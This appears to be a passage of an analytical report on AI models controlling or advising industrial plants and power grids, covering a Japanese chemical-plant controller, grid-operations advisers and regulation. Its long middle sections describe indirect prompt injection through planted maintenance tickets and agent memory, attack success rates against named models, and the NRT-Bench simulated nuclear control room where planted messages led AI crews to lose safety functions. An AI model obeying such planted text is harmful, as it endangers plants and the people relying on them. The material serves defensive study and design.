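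Defenders can use the same tools. In the project Anthropic describes, researchers at a US national laboratory used Claude to rehearse attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant in far less time than usual. An owner who finds an exposed controller this way can disconnect it before anyone else finds it.

An AI model can probably supply the general process knowledge an attacker needs, but not the knowledge specific to one plant. Its training data includes the manuals, so the attacker no longer needs to be an expert in industrial protocols or to know what a SCADA gateway is. Somebody still has to steal or observe the plant's drawings, normal readings and quirks, which are not in any manual. The Polish attackers went through e-mails and files about control-system upgrades, and a model could have sorted them in an afternoon. That would shorten the preparation for an attack like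 Stuxnet without removing the need for it, and it would add almost nothing to an attack that only aims to stop equipment.

The weaknesses have hardly changed. Default passwords, reachable controllers and poorly separated networks let in the attackers in the Polish cases, and the Siemens advisory and the Booz Allen test also concern these weaknesses. Removing them works equally well against a person and a model. But an owner may no longer have time to notice a mistake if a model needs only 16 minutes. The intruder at the smaller Polish plant spent about a week in its network before stopping the turbine, and left traces in the traffic logs on several of those days that someone could have acted on, though nobody did.

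## How much control AI models hold today

In the published cases, the AI models that directly control working equipment are narrow. Grid operators use general-purpose models mainly for advice, and general-purpose models that change settings themselves appear mostly in simulations and laboratories.

This picture is incomplete because most accounts come from vendors and satisfied customers, and a company that gave up on a trial has little reason to announce it. Owners may also have AI they didn't choose. CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work.

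### Two valves at a chemical plant

The best-known AI model that controls equipment directly runs part of a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. A distillation column there separates butadiene from other hydrocarbons with very similar boiling points. The liquid in the column has to stay near a target level to maintain product quality, and the column should be heated with as much waste heat as possible to save on steam. Rain or a sudden change in temperature disrupts both the liquid level and the heating. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators used to correct for this by adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes.

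Plants normally leave such work to PID control, which calculates

u = K₁·e + K₂·∫e dt + K₃·de/dt

where e is the gap between the target and the measurement, u is the output (here, how far a valve opens), and the three K values are numbers that an engineer tunes. The terms respond to the present gap, the gap accumulated so far, and how quickly the gap is changing. Yokogawa (2022), the automation company that supplied the AI, explains that PID copes poorly with several outside disturbances at once. The plant's more advanced, model-based controls had not managed the two valves either.

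Yokogawa and JSR, the plant's owner at the time, used reinforcement learning to train a model on a simulator of the plant, where a formula called a reward function scored each outcome. Engineers then checked the model's choices against old records and live data. For six months, operators read its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The model began setting the valves itself only after those six months.

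In a plant trial, a reinforcement learning model ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without an operator taking over and without any substandard product. After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for most of a year, in outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C. ENEOS Materials, which by then owned the plant, formally adopted the model in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) called this the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. In 2026 an ENEOS manager said the model had run for more than four years without model-related problems.

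The model sets how far those two valves open. Fixed rules limit the values it can choose, and the plant kept its alarms, its emergency shutdown equipment and its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. The model is a direct controller because no other control loop chooses the valve positions, although its commands still pass through the plant's main control system. An attacker who steered the model could move the two valves within the fixed limits, which might be enough to spoil a batch but is far less than control of the plant.

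Operators can also switch the model off, but they would then have to go back to adjusting the valves by hand every 15 minutes, because conventional automation could not handle them. After four years, few people at the plant will have done this recently. CISA lists this loss of manual skill among the risks of AI in OT.

Nearly all of the evidence comes from Yokogawa. It issued both press releases jointly with the plant's owner and published a case study, *"A world's first" is now routine*. It also sponsored the Control Global article, which reports a talk at Yokogawa's user conference. The much-quoted 40 percent saving applies only to the steam the plant had used to hold the liquid level under manual control, not to the whole plant.

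The accounts also seem to differ on how well the model handled changes to the plant. According to the 2023 release, the same model could stay in use after modifications during a shutdown, but according to the case study, a new, more stable version started after the shutdown in early 2022. Both could be true if they refer to different shutdowns. The plant's decision to keep the model for four years is better evidence of how well it worked than any of the figures, since spoiled butadiene would have cost the plant money.

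During the 35-day test, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had never considered. They are now comfortable with it, which is good for production, but automation bias could make them slower to stop a bad move.

### A language model and two heaters

The Yokkaichi model works with numbers from one process. In *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations*, Yokogawa presenter van der Bijl considered generative AI such as ChatGPT "far less applicable" to process control. But in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) of Imperial College London had language models control two small laboratory heaters, one of them constantly cooled by a fan, to hold the average temperature at a target.

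In each round, the language model receives the two temperatures, the current power settings and a written description of the heaters' physics, and proposes a power for each heater. Other AI agents check whether the proposal would bring the average temperature closer to the target and whether the power stays between 0 and 0.3 watts. If a check fails, the proposal goes back for revision. After a fixed number of attempts, the system applies the best proposal so far.

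The paper describes the result as similar to PID control, but its figures show larger errors for the language models. On the real heaters, the average error (presumably in degrees) was 0.76 for PID and 1.03 for GPT-3.5, about a third more. In simulation, the errors were 0.21 and 0.62, nearly a threefold difference. GPT-4o's error in simulation was 0.82, and two smaller models that ran on a local computer had errors of around 2. An error of one degree would be harmless in many heating jobs, so "similar" may be fair for some purposes.

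Delay was a bigger problem. On the real rig, the agents took 34 seconds on average to choose an action, and once almost 73 seconds. The heaters stayed on in the meantime, so the model was using outdated temperatures, which led to more failed checks and even longer delays. The simulation avoided this by pausing the heaters while the model worked.

The models also made mistakes in physics. A heater's temperature T follows

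m·c·dT/dt = Q − U·A·(T − Tₐ) − ε·σ·A·(T⁴ − Tₐ⁴)

where m·c is the energy needed to warm the heater by one degree, Q is the electrical power and Tₐ is the temperature of the room. The second term on the right is heat lost to the air, and the third is heat lost as radiation. In one example the language model left the losses out. In another it covered the whole half-minute in a single step, although the losses change as the heater warms. It also gave both heaters equal power when one was already hotter. In one comparison, its predicted temperature was 0.09 degrees too high after 3 seconds and 3.31 degrees too high after 30. The prediction climbed at a steady rate, as it would if no heat escaped.

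A second experiment suited language models better. The researchers generated random maps of a plant's possible states and the permitted moves between them, then asked the models for a route from a fault back to normal operation. GPT-4o found a valid route on every map within five retries. A small open model solved only 30 percent of the largest maps and often repeated routes it had just been told to avoid. A textbook search program solves the same puzzle without error in a fraction of a second, so the experiment mostly shows that a language model can follow a plant's written rules when something else checks its answers.

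These language models are old, and newer ones would probably make fewer physics errors. The delay might not shrink as much, because models that reason at length can be slower. ABB, which makes industrial control equipment, funds the laboratory, but the paper's conclusions are modest. The paper still recommends PID where timing matters and suggests that language models start as advisers on non-critical work.

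### Advisers in grid operations

California's grid operator, the California ISO, has gone further than most in using a language model in its daily operations. Power companies have to notify the ISO before they take a line or a generator out of service for maintenance. It receives more than 700 new requests a day across the western states whose grid reliability it coordinates, and checking them takes its analysts about 40 hours of work.

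California ISO began a trial of a system called Genie in July 2025, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). Genie was in regular use by the summer of 2026, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the company that built it. Each night, Genie's AI agents examine more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes and flag anything unusual. Other agents answer questions about operating procedures, with citations, or monitor critical outages as conditions change.

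Genie has little authority. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, two California ISO staff members, wrote during the trial in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that operators would keep the final decision and that the AI's suggestions would remain advisory. Khuhro says the same of the system now in use. The outages Genie helps manage are mostly planned maintenance, and it does not switch anything off or on. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports an OATI executive's claim that California would be the first state to "actively manage power outages with AI", which is easy to misread without this context.

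An AI that only advises can still affect what happens. A reviewer with hundreds of requests will naturally start with the ones Genie has flagged, so a dangerous request that Genie fails to flag may get less attention than it would have before. At the industry panel Khuhro describes, someone asked about missed events, and the speakers recommended testing the AI against older methods and keeping people involved. Khuhro gives no figure for how often Genie misses something.

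At Duke Energy, a large US utility, AI agents help study whether the grid can handle a new power plant. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports that the agents cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours, a figure that comes from Amazon Web Services, which sells them. Conventional software still simulates the grid's physics, and engineers make the final decisions. A mistake by the agents could lead to a badly planned connection years later, but it could not immediately trip a breaker.

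Other tools are at an earlier stage. A US national laboratory is developing eGridGPT, which combines a language model with a simulated copy of the grid to advise control-room operators, according to NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025). *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) shows a version that sorts alarms using a model on the operator's own premises. *GridCoPilot for Thermal Events* (2026) describes a tool that turns questions about heatwaves and cold spells into database queries that an engineer can read.

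| System | Model | Role | What it can change | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi distillation column | Narrow | Direct controller | Two valves, within limits | Routine use |
| California ISO maintenance review | General-purpose | Adviser | Nothing directly | Routine use |
| Duke Energy connection studies | AI agents, presumably general-purpose | Adviser | Data and files for studies | In use |
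| eGridGPT | General-purpose | Adviser | Nothing directly | Research |
| Imperial College heaters | General-purpose | Direct controller | Power of two small heaters | Laboratory |
| Grid agents such as Grid-Agent | General-purpose | Supervisor | Settings on a simulated grid | Research |

None of the systems in the table is a general-purpose supervisor at a working plant, which is the AI agent's role on the solar line. The solar line example is therefore somewhat ahead of published practice, although a plant that automated an adviser's workflow would have such a supervisor.

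Poor record-keeping may limit utilities' use of AI more than the technology does. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, but that outputs nobody can audit limit wider use. One expert told her that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". Investigators would need that information after an attack.

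### Why operators want AI

Grid operators have a reasonable case for using AI summaries. They have more data to watch and more situations to plan for than their predecessors did, often with less experience. The national laboratory that developed eGridGPT gives the example of a control room that receives 1,000 alarms in an hour. No person can read them all properly, so without an AI summary, even an imperfect one, most alarms may go unread.

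Delay has drawbacks too. More than 2,000 gigawatts of power plants and storage were waiting for a US grid connection at the end of 2025, and the projects that started up that year had typically waited more than five years. There aren't enough qualified engineers to do the connection studies faster. Faster calculation would also let operators examine more possible failures. MeriTalk reports that a grid model from Argonne National Laboratory ran 4,000 times faster in demonstrations than most utilities can manage today. The US Department of Energy is funding more such work, including tools to support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

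Companies that run process plants make a similar argument about staff. Vyas and Mercangöz cite a forecast that US manufacturers could have 2.1 million unfilled jobs by 2030. Van der Bijl cites expert estimates that more than 65 percent of industrial control loops perform below their potential and that up to 30 percent run in manual mode. Those estimates serve the interests of a company that sells AI controllers, and retuning the existing PID rules would fix some of those loops. But the Yokkaichi operators had tried conventional automation on their two valves without success.

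Most of these benefits don't require a model to act on its own. A model can summarize alarms, check maintenance requests and prepare studies while an operator makes the final decisions. The Yokkaichi plant is the exception, because if its AI had only given advice, somebody would have had to enter valve settings day and night. Even so, the ENEOS manager advised other plants to use AI only where conventional control falls short, and never as the sole safeguard.

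### Official advice and binding rules

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published guidance that places language models mainly in business systems, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. Some of the California system's agents follow grid conditions as they change, so it only just fits that description.

The agencies warn against letting language models make safety decisions because they doubt the models' reliability. A language model can give a plausible but false answer, and an operator may act on it. When AI only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest putting them through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. They are more wary of AI that acts, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it, and they advise owners to limit what it controls without a person involved.

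They also want every AI-enabled process to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. Where possible, the plant should send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection into the control network. Logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity. Owners should ask suppliers for a way to turn AI features off.

The Yokkaichi plant follows much of this advice, with staged testing, limits and an off switch, but nobody approves each valve movement. Skipping that approval seems defensible for two valves on a slow process that people used to adjust every 15 minutes. It would be much harder to defend for a language model with authority over a whole power line.

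The document states that its guidance is voluntary. It also warns that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required for critical infrastructure. Several companies that sell industrial security products contributed to the guidance, though its advice to consider simpler technology first does little to serve their interests.

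In North America, the binding cybersecurity rules for the high-voltage grid are the CIP standards of NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability. They cover, among other things, who can access a control-room computer, and they also apply to an AI tool running on one. But a tool that meets every access rule can still give bad advice. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes a newer initiative that addresses this problem more directly, with a shared method for judging whether an AI system is ready for grid operations. The method includes categories for how independently the system acts and what guardrails it has. NERC and several large grid operators are founding members of the initiative, but the method is an industry toolkit, not a NERC standard.

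The European Union has gone further on paper, with an AI Act that treats AI systems as high-risk when they serve as safety components in running critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. The Act defines a safety component partly by whether its failure would endanger people or property. An AI supervisor that could damage equipment on a power line may well qualify, but it is less clear whether a tool that only summarises maintenance requests would. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and protect the system against attacks such as tampering with its training data. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, so a European utility that installs an AI supervisor now can run it for about a year before they take effect.

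## Instructions hidden in the text an AI controller reads

Cybersecurity rules for the grid mostly govern who can log in to a computer. But an attacker can influence a language model without logging in, by writing instructions that the model later reads and follows. The attacker can type them into the model's prompt (direct prompt injection) or plant them in a document, message or web page that the model opens (indirect prompt injection).

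Indirect prompt injection matters more for a plant than the direct kind. Few outsiders can type into a control-room agent's prompt, but contractors, suppliers and neighbouring companies regularly send plants paperwork.

### How the text gets in

An AI agent starts with its developer's standing instructions and a user's request, then repeatedly picks a tool and reads what it returns before picking the next one. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary programs receive different inputs through separate channels, whereas an agent keeps everything in one running text. Labels mark where the instructions end and a retrieved document begins, but the model processes the labels as part of the same text, and a planted sentence can influence it more than the operator's instructions do.

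A plant produces a lot of text that could contain such a sentence. Most of the entries below come from the message channels that *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) opened to attackers in a simulated nuclear control room. The alarm notes and equipment descriptions come from Rafy's list of untrusted grid inputs.

| Text that the agent reads | Who could plant something in it |
|---|---|
| Work orders and maintenance tickets | A contractor, or anyone who can file one |
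| Regulators' notices, public enquiries | An outsider using a false name |
| Messages from managers or maintenance staff | An outsider posing as an insider |
| Vendor notices, draft procedures | Someone who has broken into a supplier |
| Alarm notes, equipment descriptions | Anyone who can edit the records |
| Reports from other AI agents | Someone who has already misled one of those agents |

Hidden instructions don't have to take effect at once. Some agents save notes for later tasks, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a planted document can corrupt this memory and influence an unrelated task weeks later. One experiment in the survey reported a 98.2 percent success rate at inserting false entries into an agent's memory. If a plant were attacked this way, an investigator who read only the tickets from the day the attack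 took effect would find nothing wrong.

### A note on the solar line

Suppose three solar plants ask the grid operator to raise their export caps, and raising them would push the highest voltage on the line to 1.053, just above the limit of 1.05. The AI agent collects the voltage estimates, the network records and the open maintenance tickets for that stretch of line. One ticket contains a sentence written to make the agent treat the request as already approved.

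If the agent follows the instruction in the ticket, it raises the caps, and the local controllers apply them as they would any valid setpoint. If the owner left the short fixed rule running underneath, it starts lowering the caps again within seconds of measuring a voltage above 1.05, regardless of the ticket. If the agent has replaced the rule, or can change its threshold, the voltage stays high until someone notices or the solar plants disconnect themselves.

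The same ticket could instead contain a false fact, which could fool a human dispatcher as easily as a model. A sentence addressed to software would probably seem odd to a dispatcher, but the dispatcher might never see it. In 27 of the 37 attack studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the attackers tried to hide the text, some by burying it in long documents and others by encoding it or placing it in images.

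### The NCSC's argument

Programs use a language called SQL to give commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into an SQL command, the visitor can type a piece of SQL and make the database run it. This is called SQL injection, and prompt injection looks like the same mistake. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by its technical director David C in December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) disputed many security engineers' assumption that the two will have the same cure.

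Databases have a real fix for injected commands. A program can send the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database then never runs the text as a command. This works because a database engine is built to handle commands and data differently.

Current language models don't separate instructions from data. A model takes the text so far and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one, and it receives both the operator's voltage limit and a stranger's ticket as tokens. Developers can train a model to give priority to trusted instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan that text for signs of an attack. David C considers such measures worthwhile but sees them as adding the distinction to a technology that lacks it. They reduce the risk but may never fix the flaw completely.

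Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if someone who lacks its authority can trick it into using that authority for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". An owner should therefore assume that a successful attacker can do whatever the model's tools can do, and should limit those tools with checks that are not themselves language models. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice.

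The premise about current models seems right, and most of the argument depends on it. The prediction is less certain. A future model might have a truly separate input for data, and David C writes only that a full fix may never come. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, goes further and calls prevention impossible in the general case. OpenAI's view is closer to the NCSC's. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. An owner buying an agent now doesn't need to settle this, because the advice about permissions holds for any model that can still be fooled sometimes.

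### Fixed software obeys strangers too

Devices that use common industrial protocols will often carry out any well-formed command, whoever sends it. The sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire carried out an attacker's commands this way in 2000. If a PLC will stop a pump for anybody who can reach it, it may seem odd to worry about an AI agent that sometimes follows instructions hidden in a maintenance ticket.

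The PLC tests by Zhou and colleagues provide some data on this objection. Their attacking agents read data from a commercial PLC in 142 of 240 runs. In 141 of those runs the PLC also accepted a changed value, and in 137 the running process used the value that was changed. The researchers had deliberately left the controllers writable, so a carefully configured plant should resist these attacks better, but the Polish attacks show that many plants aren't carefully configured.

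So fixed software is not a safe baseline, and a comparison that treats it as one is biased against AI. But the attackers in those tests could already reach the PLC over the network, which a firewall can prevent. A firewall does little against a forged maintenance ticket, because it has to let maintenance tickets through.

Adding an agent doesn't remove the older weakness either. The agent sends its decisions to the same PLCs, so attackers now have two ways into the plant. Even a PLC that checks who sent a command would accept one from a misled agent, because the agent's credentials are valid.

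### People can be fooled as well

In Lee and colleagues' paper, the attackers posed as managers, invented deadlines and built up from small requests to large ones. Fraudsters used all these tactics on people long before computers existed. The 2015 intrusion in Ukraine began when employees opened infected e-mail attachments. The NCSC's argument does not answer the objection that people can be tricked too, because David C compares language models with databases rather than with human dispatchers.

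One difference is that an attacker could practise on a rented copy of a model and send the plant only the version of an attack that worked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts worked. Nobody could try that many false stories on one human dispatcher without being noticed. Attacks that beat the most resistant models also worked on other models 44 to 81 percent of the time.

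A dispatcher also knows that a repair ticket has no authority to approve anything. But people get tired, and a dispatcher may check the fortieth ticket of a night shift less carefully than a model would. Lee and colleagues did not put human operators through the same sessions as their AI operators, so we can't tell from their results which is easier to fool. The objection is still right that removing the AI would not remove the risk of deception.

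### Newer models resist more

Recent test results are the most serious challenge to the NCSC's pessimism. In July 2026 Anthropic published figures for its model Claude Opus 5 on 1,130 indirect injections. The attacks came from a later round of the same competition, which the security company Gray Swan runs with government institutes and AI developers.

| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
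|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran the comparison and makes the four Claude models in it, which is a reason for some caution. However, it tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the rival models ran on their public services, which may include such safeguards.

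A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance for a single attempt. For Opus 5 this gives about 3 percent after 15 attempts, and the measured figure is 2. For GPT-5.6 Sol, with p at 3.1 percent, it gives about 38 percent, and the measured figure is 20. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker less than the formula implies, presumably because a model that resists one attack also tends to resist similar ones. They do still help, and an agent that reads hundreds of documents a day offers many chances. Each failure may also leave a trace, which is why David C recommends logging what the model reads and does.

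Adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker got 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56 percent of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but it succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios. Adding a safeguard that inspects incoming text reduced that to 4 scenarios. The attacker had been tuned on these same scenarios, an advantage few real attackers would have.

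Resistance also depends on the setting. Mythos 5 was almost as resistant as Opus 5 in the table above, but in a test of web browsing without safeguards, 29.7 percent of attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded, compared with 3.7 percent of those on Opus 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attack on either model worked in any of the 129 browsing scenarios. None of these tests involved industrial equipment, and given the Mythos 5 result, a good score in them may not carry over to a control room.

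A plant may not be running one of the best models, because industrial software tends to stay in service for years and some owners will prefer a smaller model that runs on their own premises. In *INFUSE* (2026), which tested older and smaller models among others, an average of 19.6 percent of attacked runs ended with a compromised agent. The organisers of the public competition found that a model's family and training mattered more to its resistance than its general ability, so buying a more capable model does not reliably solve the problem.

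The improvement has been much faster than the NCSC's comparison with databases suggests. Developers evidently don't think they have finished. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection and other leading developers are sponsoring a public contest with large prizes for indirect injections against working agents. Schneier says that the general problem has no solution but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. For the owner of the solar line, a better model makes the planted ticket less likely to work, but the owner still has to decide how much the agent should be able to do when one does.

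### Designs that assume the model can be fooled

If an owner can't rely on the model to ignore planted instructions, the design around the model has to limit what those instructions can do. One approach separates control flow (the steps the agent will take) from data flow (the information it handles). On the solar line, the agent would plan its steps from the operator's request alone, before opening any tickets: fetch the voltage estimates, read the tickets, calculate the new voltage, and approve only if the result is below 1.05. A ticket could supply a fact, such as which section of line is out of service, but it could not add a step or remove the calculation.

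This blocks the planted approval in the earlier example. It doesn't stop a false fact, which enters the calculation as ordinary data. It also works badly when an agent must decide what to do from what it reads. Wang and colleagues point out that many real tasks are like this, and that most earlier tests of defences left them out. In a storm, for example, the crews' reports determine what the operator should do next, so no plan made beforehand will last long. When the researchers tested eight defences on such tasks, none combined strong protection, usefulness and speed. Some of the strictest cost up to three times as much to run as an unprotected agent. Others refused so early that the agent was of little use for complex work.

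Another approach changes the agent's permissions according to what it has read. David C takes the rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. If the agent has read text from n sources, and Aᵢ is the set of actions that source i could take without the agent's help, then the agent may take only the actions in

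A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

that is, the actions open to every one of them. A grid operator can change export caps. A contractor can file tickets but can't touch the caps. Once the agent has read the contractor's ticket, the caps are off limits to it, and it can only pass a recommendation to a dispatcher.

The rule is simple to check and doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. But it takes away the agent's authority just when the agent has read the most useful information. An owner could reduce this problem by having a separate model, with no tools, read the tickets and fill in a short form with fixed choices, which is all the controlling agent would see. An attacker could still cause a false entry on the form but couldn't insert their own text. The owner would also have to apply the rule to the agent's memory. If the agent saves a note based on a contractor's ticket, that note should still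 carry the contractor's permissions a month later, or the delayed attack that Chu describes would bypass the rule.

Under either design, the agent can still make a bad decision within its permissions. The owner can add a gate, a check outside the model that allows or blocks each proposed action. A gate might be a fixed limit, like the limits on the two valves at Yokkaichi, or a calculation of the action's physical effect. The calculation is only as accurate as the measurements it uses.

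### An attack on a simulated nuclear control room

NRT-Bench, published in June 2026, is one of the few tests in which planted messages lead to a physical outcome, though a simulated one. Lee and colleagues built a simple model of a nuclear power plant and gave it a crew of five AI operators. A senior reactor operator makes the final decisions. One operator runs the reactor side, another runs the turbine side, a fourth handles minor field work, and a safety adviser reviews the decisions. In each run, the same language model plays all five roles.

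The plant has six critical safety functions, including control of the nuclear reaction, removal of heat from the core and containment of radioactivity. The simulator recalculates at every step whether each is intact, degraded or lost. An attack succeeds when any function is lost, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of what the operators wrote.

The attacker can only send messages, through four channels: as an outsider, as a manager or maintenance worker, as a supplier, or as a compromised AI assistant that the crew sometimes consults. Each session allows up to ten messages. After each message, the attacker gets a short summary of what it set off and can adjust the next one. The attacker in these experiments was itself a language model.

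Some protection is always on. Fixed rules rate how serious each proposed action is, so an operator can't pass off a major action as routine. The rules block a few actions outright, such as disabling a safety system, and send other serious ones to a simulated human supervisor for approval. So when the crew lost a function, the cause must have been actions that these checks allowed or the crew's failure to act.

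#### The same attacks on four models

For the main comparison, the researchers replayed 149 recorded sessions, word for word, against each of four models.

| Model | Sessions that ended with a lost safety function | Share | Sessions that beat only this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 | 11.4% | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7% | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 | 12.1% | 9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 | 11.4% | 8 |

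Fifty attack sessions succeeded against at least one model, but none succeeded against all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have almost entirely different weaknesses. They suggest that a panel of different models, each with a veto, could be much safer than any one of them. Such a panel would have stopped every attack in this set. They describe this as an upper bound, since a real panel would be slower and an attacker could target its weakest model. The panel might also veto an action the plant urgently needs.

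The study shows that the four models don't share one obvious weakness, but it doesn't show that each has a stable weakness of its own. If each model had failed at random, at its own rate and independently of the others, we would expect about 55 sessions to succeed against at least one model and 0.02 to succeed against all four. The actual counts, 50 and zero, are close to that. The researchers also ran each model only once, so some of the failures may be due to chance, and the same model might have failed in different sessions on a second run.

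#### Defences that helped one model and not another

In a larger experiment with 574 sessions per model, the attacker wrote new messages for each of two models. GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 23.7 percent of sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5 percent, both far above their rates in the replay. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers selected the 149 replayed sessions, but the gap also fits the general finding that tests with fixed attacks understate what an adaptive attacker can do.

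The researchers then compared sessions with and without ten optional defences, such as checking a sender's signature, requiring a second operator's agreement and limiting how fast messages can arrive. With all ten on, GPT-5.4 mini's rate fell from 27.1 to 20.2 percent, while Haiku's rose from 36.4 to 38.5 percent, an increase that could easily be chance.

The safety adviser's effect differed more sharply between the models. With the plant running normally and all the other defences on, adding the adviser cut GPT-5.4 mini's losses from 15 sessions in 72 to one, while Haiku's rose from 24 to 31. The records show that the Haiku adviser approved many requests from false authorities that the GPT adviser turned down, which may explain the difference. With 72 sessions in each group, the benefit to GPT-5.4 mini is probably real, but the harm to Haiku could be noise. The safest reading is that an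 AI adviser is no better a defence than the model behind it, and that an owner should test the two together.

#### What limits the result

The simulated plant is a set of 14 changing numbers with some rules, not a physical model of a reactor, so the percentages don't measure how often a real plant would fail. The human supervisor is also a set of fixed rules. A real supervisor might have phoned someone or approved more than the rules did. The paper calls its four models frontier models, but all are small or mid-sized, and the best models of 2026 would probably do better.

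The paper also gives no failure rate for crews that nobody attacked, even though 94 of the 149 replayed sessions start with a coolant leak that could make a careless crew lose a safety function without an attack. For the two models with published figures, though, the leak seems to have made little difference. Gemma lost a safety function in 6 of its 55 normal sessions and 12 of its 94 leak sessions, while Qwen lost one in 8 normal sessions and 9 leak sessions. Most of the losses came within the first three messages, so a human watching the exchange would have had little time to step in.

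### Does a hijacked controller know what the attacker doesn't?

An AI controller can access much of the plant knowledge that attackers have needed to cause precise or hidden damage. But an outsider who hijacks the agent on the solar line may still need to know something about the line, because the agent may not be able to work out the harmful action by itself.

Some evidence points that way. Zhou and colleagues told their attacking agents what the process did and what harm to cause, but not which protocol the PLC used or what its memory contained. The agents had to work that out by trial and error, yet they reached the physical goal in nearly a third of runs. In a follow-up, the researchers let the agents see more of the process, including intermediate measurements and the state of the control loops. Among runs in which the agents changed something relevant, the success rate rose from 44.2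 to 64.0 percent. The researchers warn against combining a detailed view of a process with permission to change it. An AI supervisor has both because its job requires them.

However, those agents worked for the attacker from the start, so nobody had to trick them. The same is true of the AI in the failed attempt on the Mexican water utility that Dragos analysed. Both cases support the weaker claim that a model can make up for an attacker's ignorance, but neither involved a plant's own controller.

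NRT-Bench comes closer, because its attackers had only messages and a rough summary of the plant's condition, yet they sometimes brought the plant to an unsafe state. But the loss of any safety function counted as a success, whether or not the attacker had aimed at it. The attackers' goals, which included silencing a particular pressure alarm, were also chosen by researchers who knew the simulated plant well, so the test's outsider was not as ignorant of the plant as the inference requires.

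The inference also has a problem that none of these studies addresses. The controller will probably refuse an open request to cause damage, since developers train models to decline such requests. An attacker who disguises the request as routine work has to know which task will cause the damage, which is the knowledge the controller was supposed to provide.

On the solar line, an attacker could get round this crudely with a note that persuades the agent to approve every release. Sooner or later an unsafe release would get through, and the attacker wouldn't need to know which one. It would cause a visible overvoltage at a time the attacker didn't choose. For damage that is precise, delayed or hidden, the inference is still a guess. A fair test would specify the damage in advance, let the attackers reach the controller only through text, and vary how much the controller could look up about the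 plant. If the attackers did better as the controller's information grew, while their own stayed the same, that would be good evidence for the inference.

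## False measurements, and safety checks that rely on them

A gate that calculates the physical effect of an action can stop an AI model that has followed a planted instruction, but only if the gate's measurements are correct. An attacker who can falsify measurements may not need to plant any text, and fixed control software is just as vulnerable to this attack. For example, if the sensor on the solar line reports 1.045 when the true voltage is 1.055, the short fixed rule takes no action.

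False readings can wreck a plant even without an attacker. In December 2005 they led to the collapse of a reservoir at Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant in Missouri that pumps water up a mountain when demand is low and releases it through turbines when demand is high. A PLC calculated the water level from pressure sensors in a plastic pipe inside the reservoir and stopped the pumps when the water reached a set level. The pipe had shifted, and Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, an investigation for the US energy regulator, concluded that the readings were about 4 feet too low. On the morning of the accident, an operator stopped the last pump, as instructed, at an indicated level of 1,593.7 feet, just before it would have stopped automatically. But the water had already risen over the wall, whose top was at 1,597 feet at its lowest point. The wall gave way and the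 reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes.

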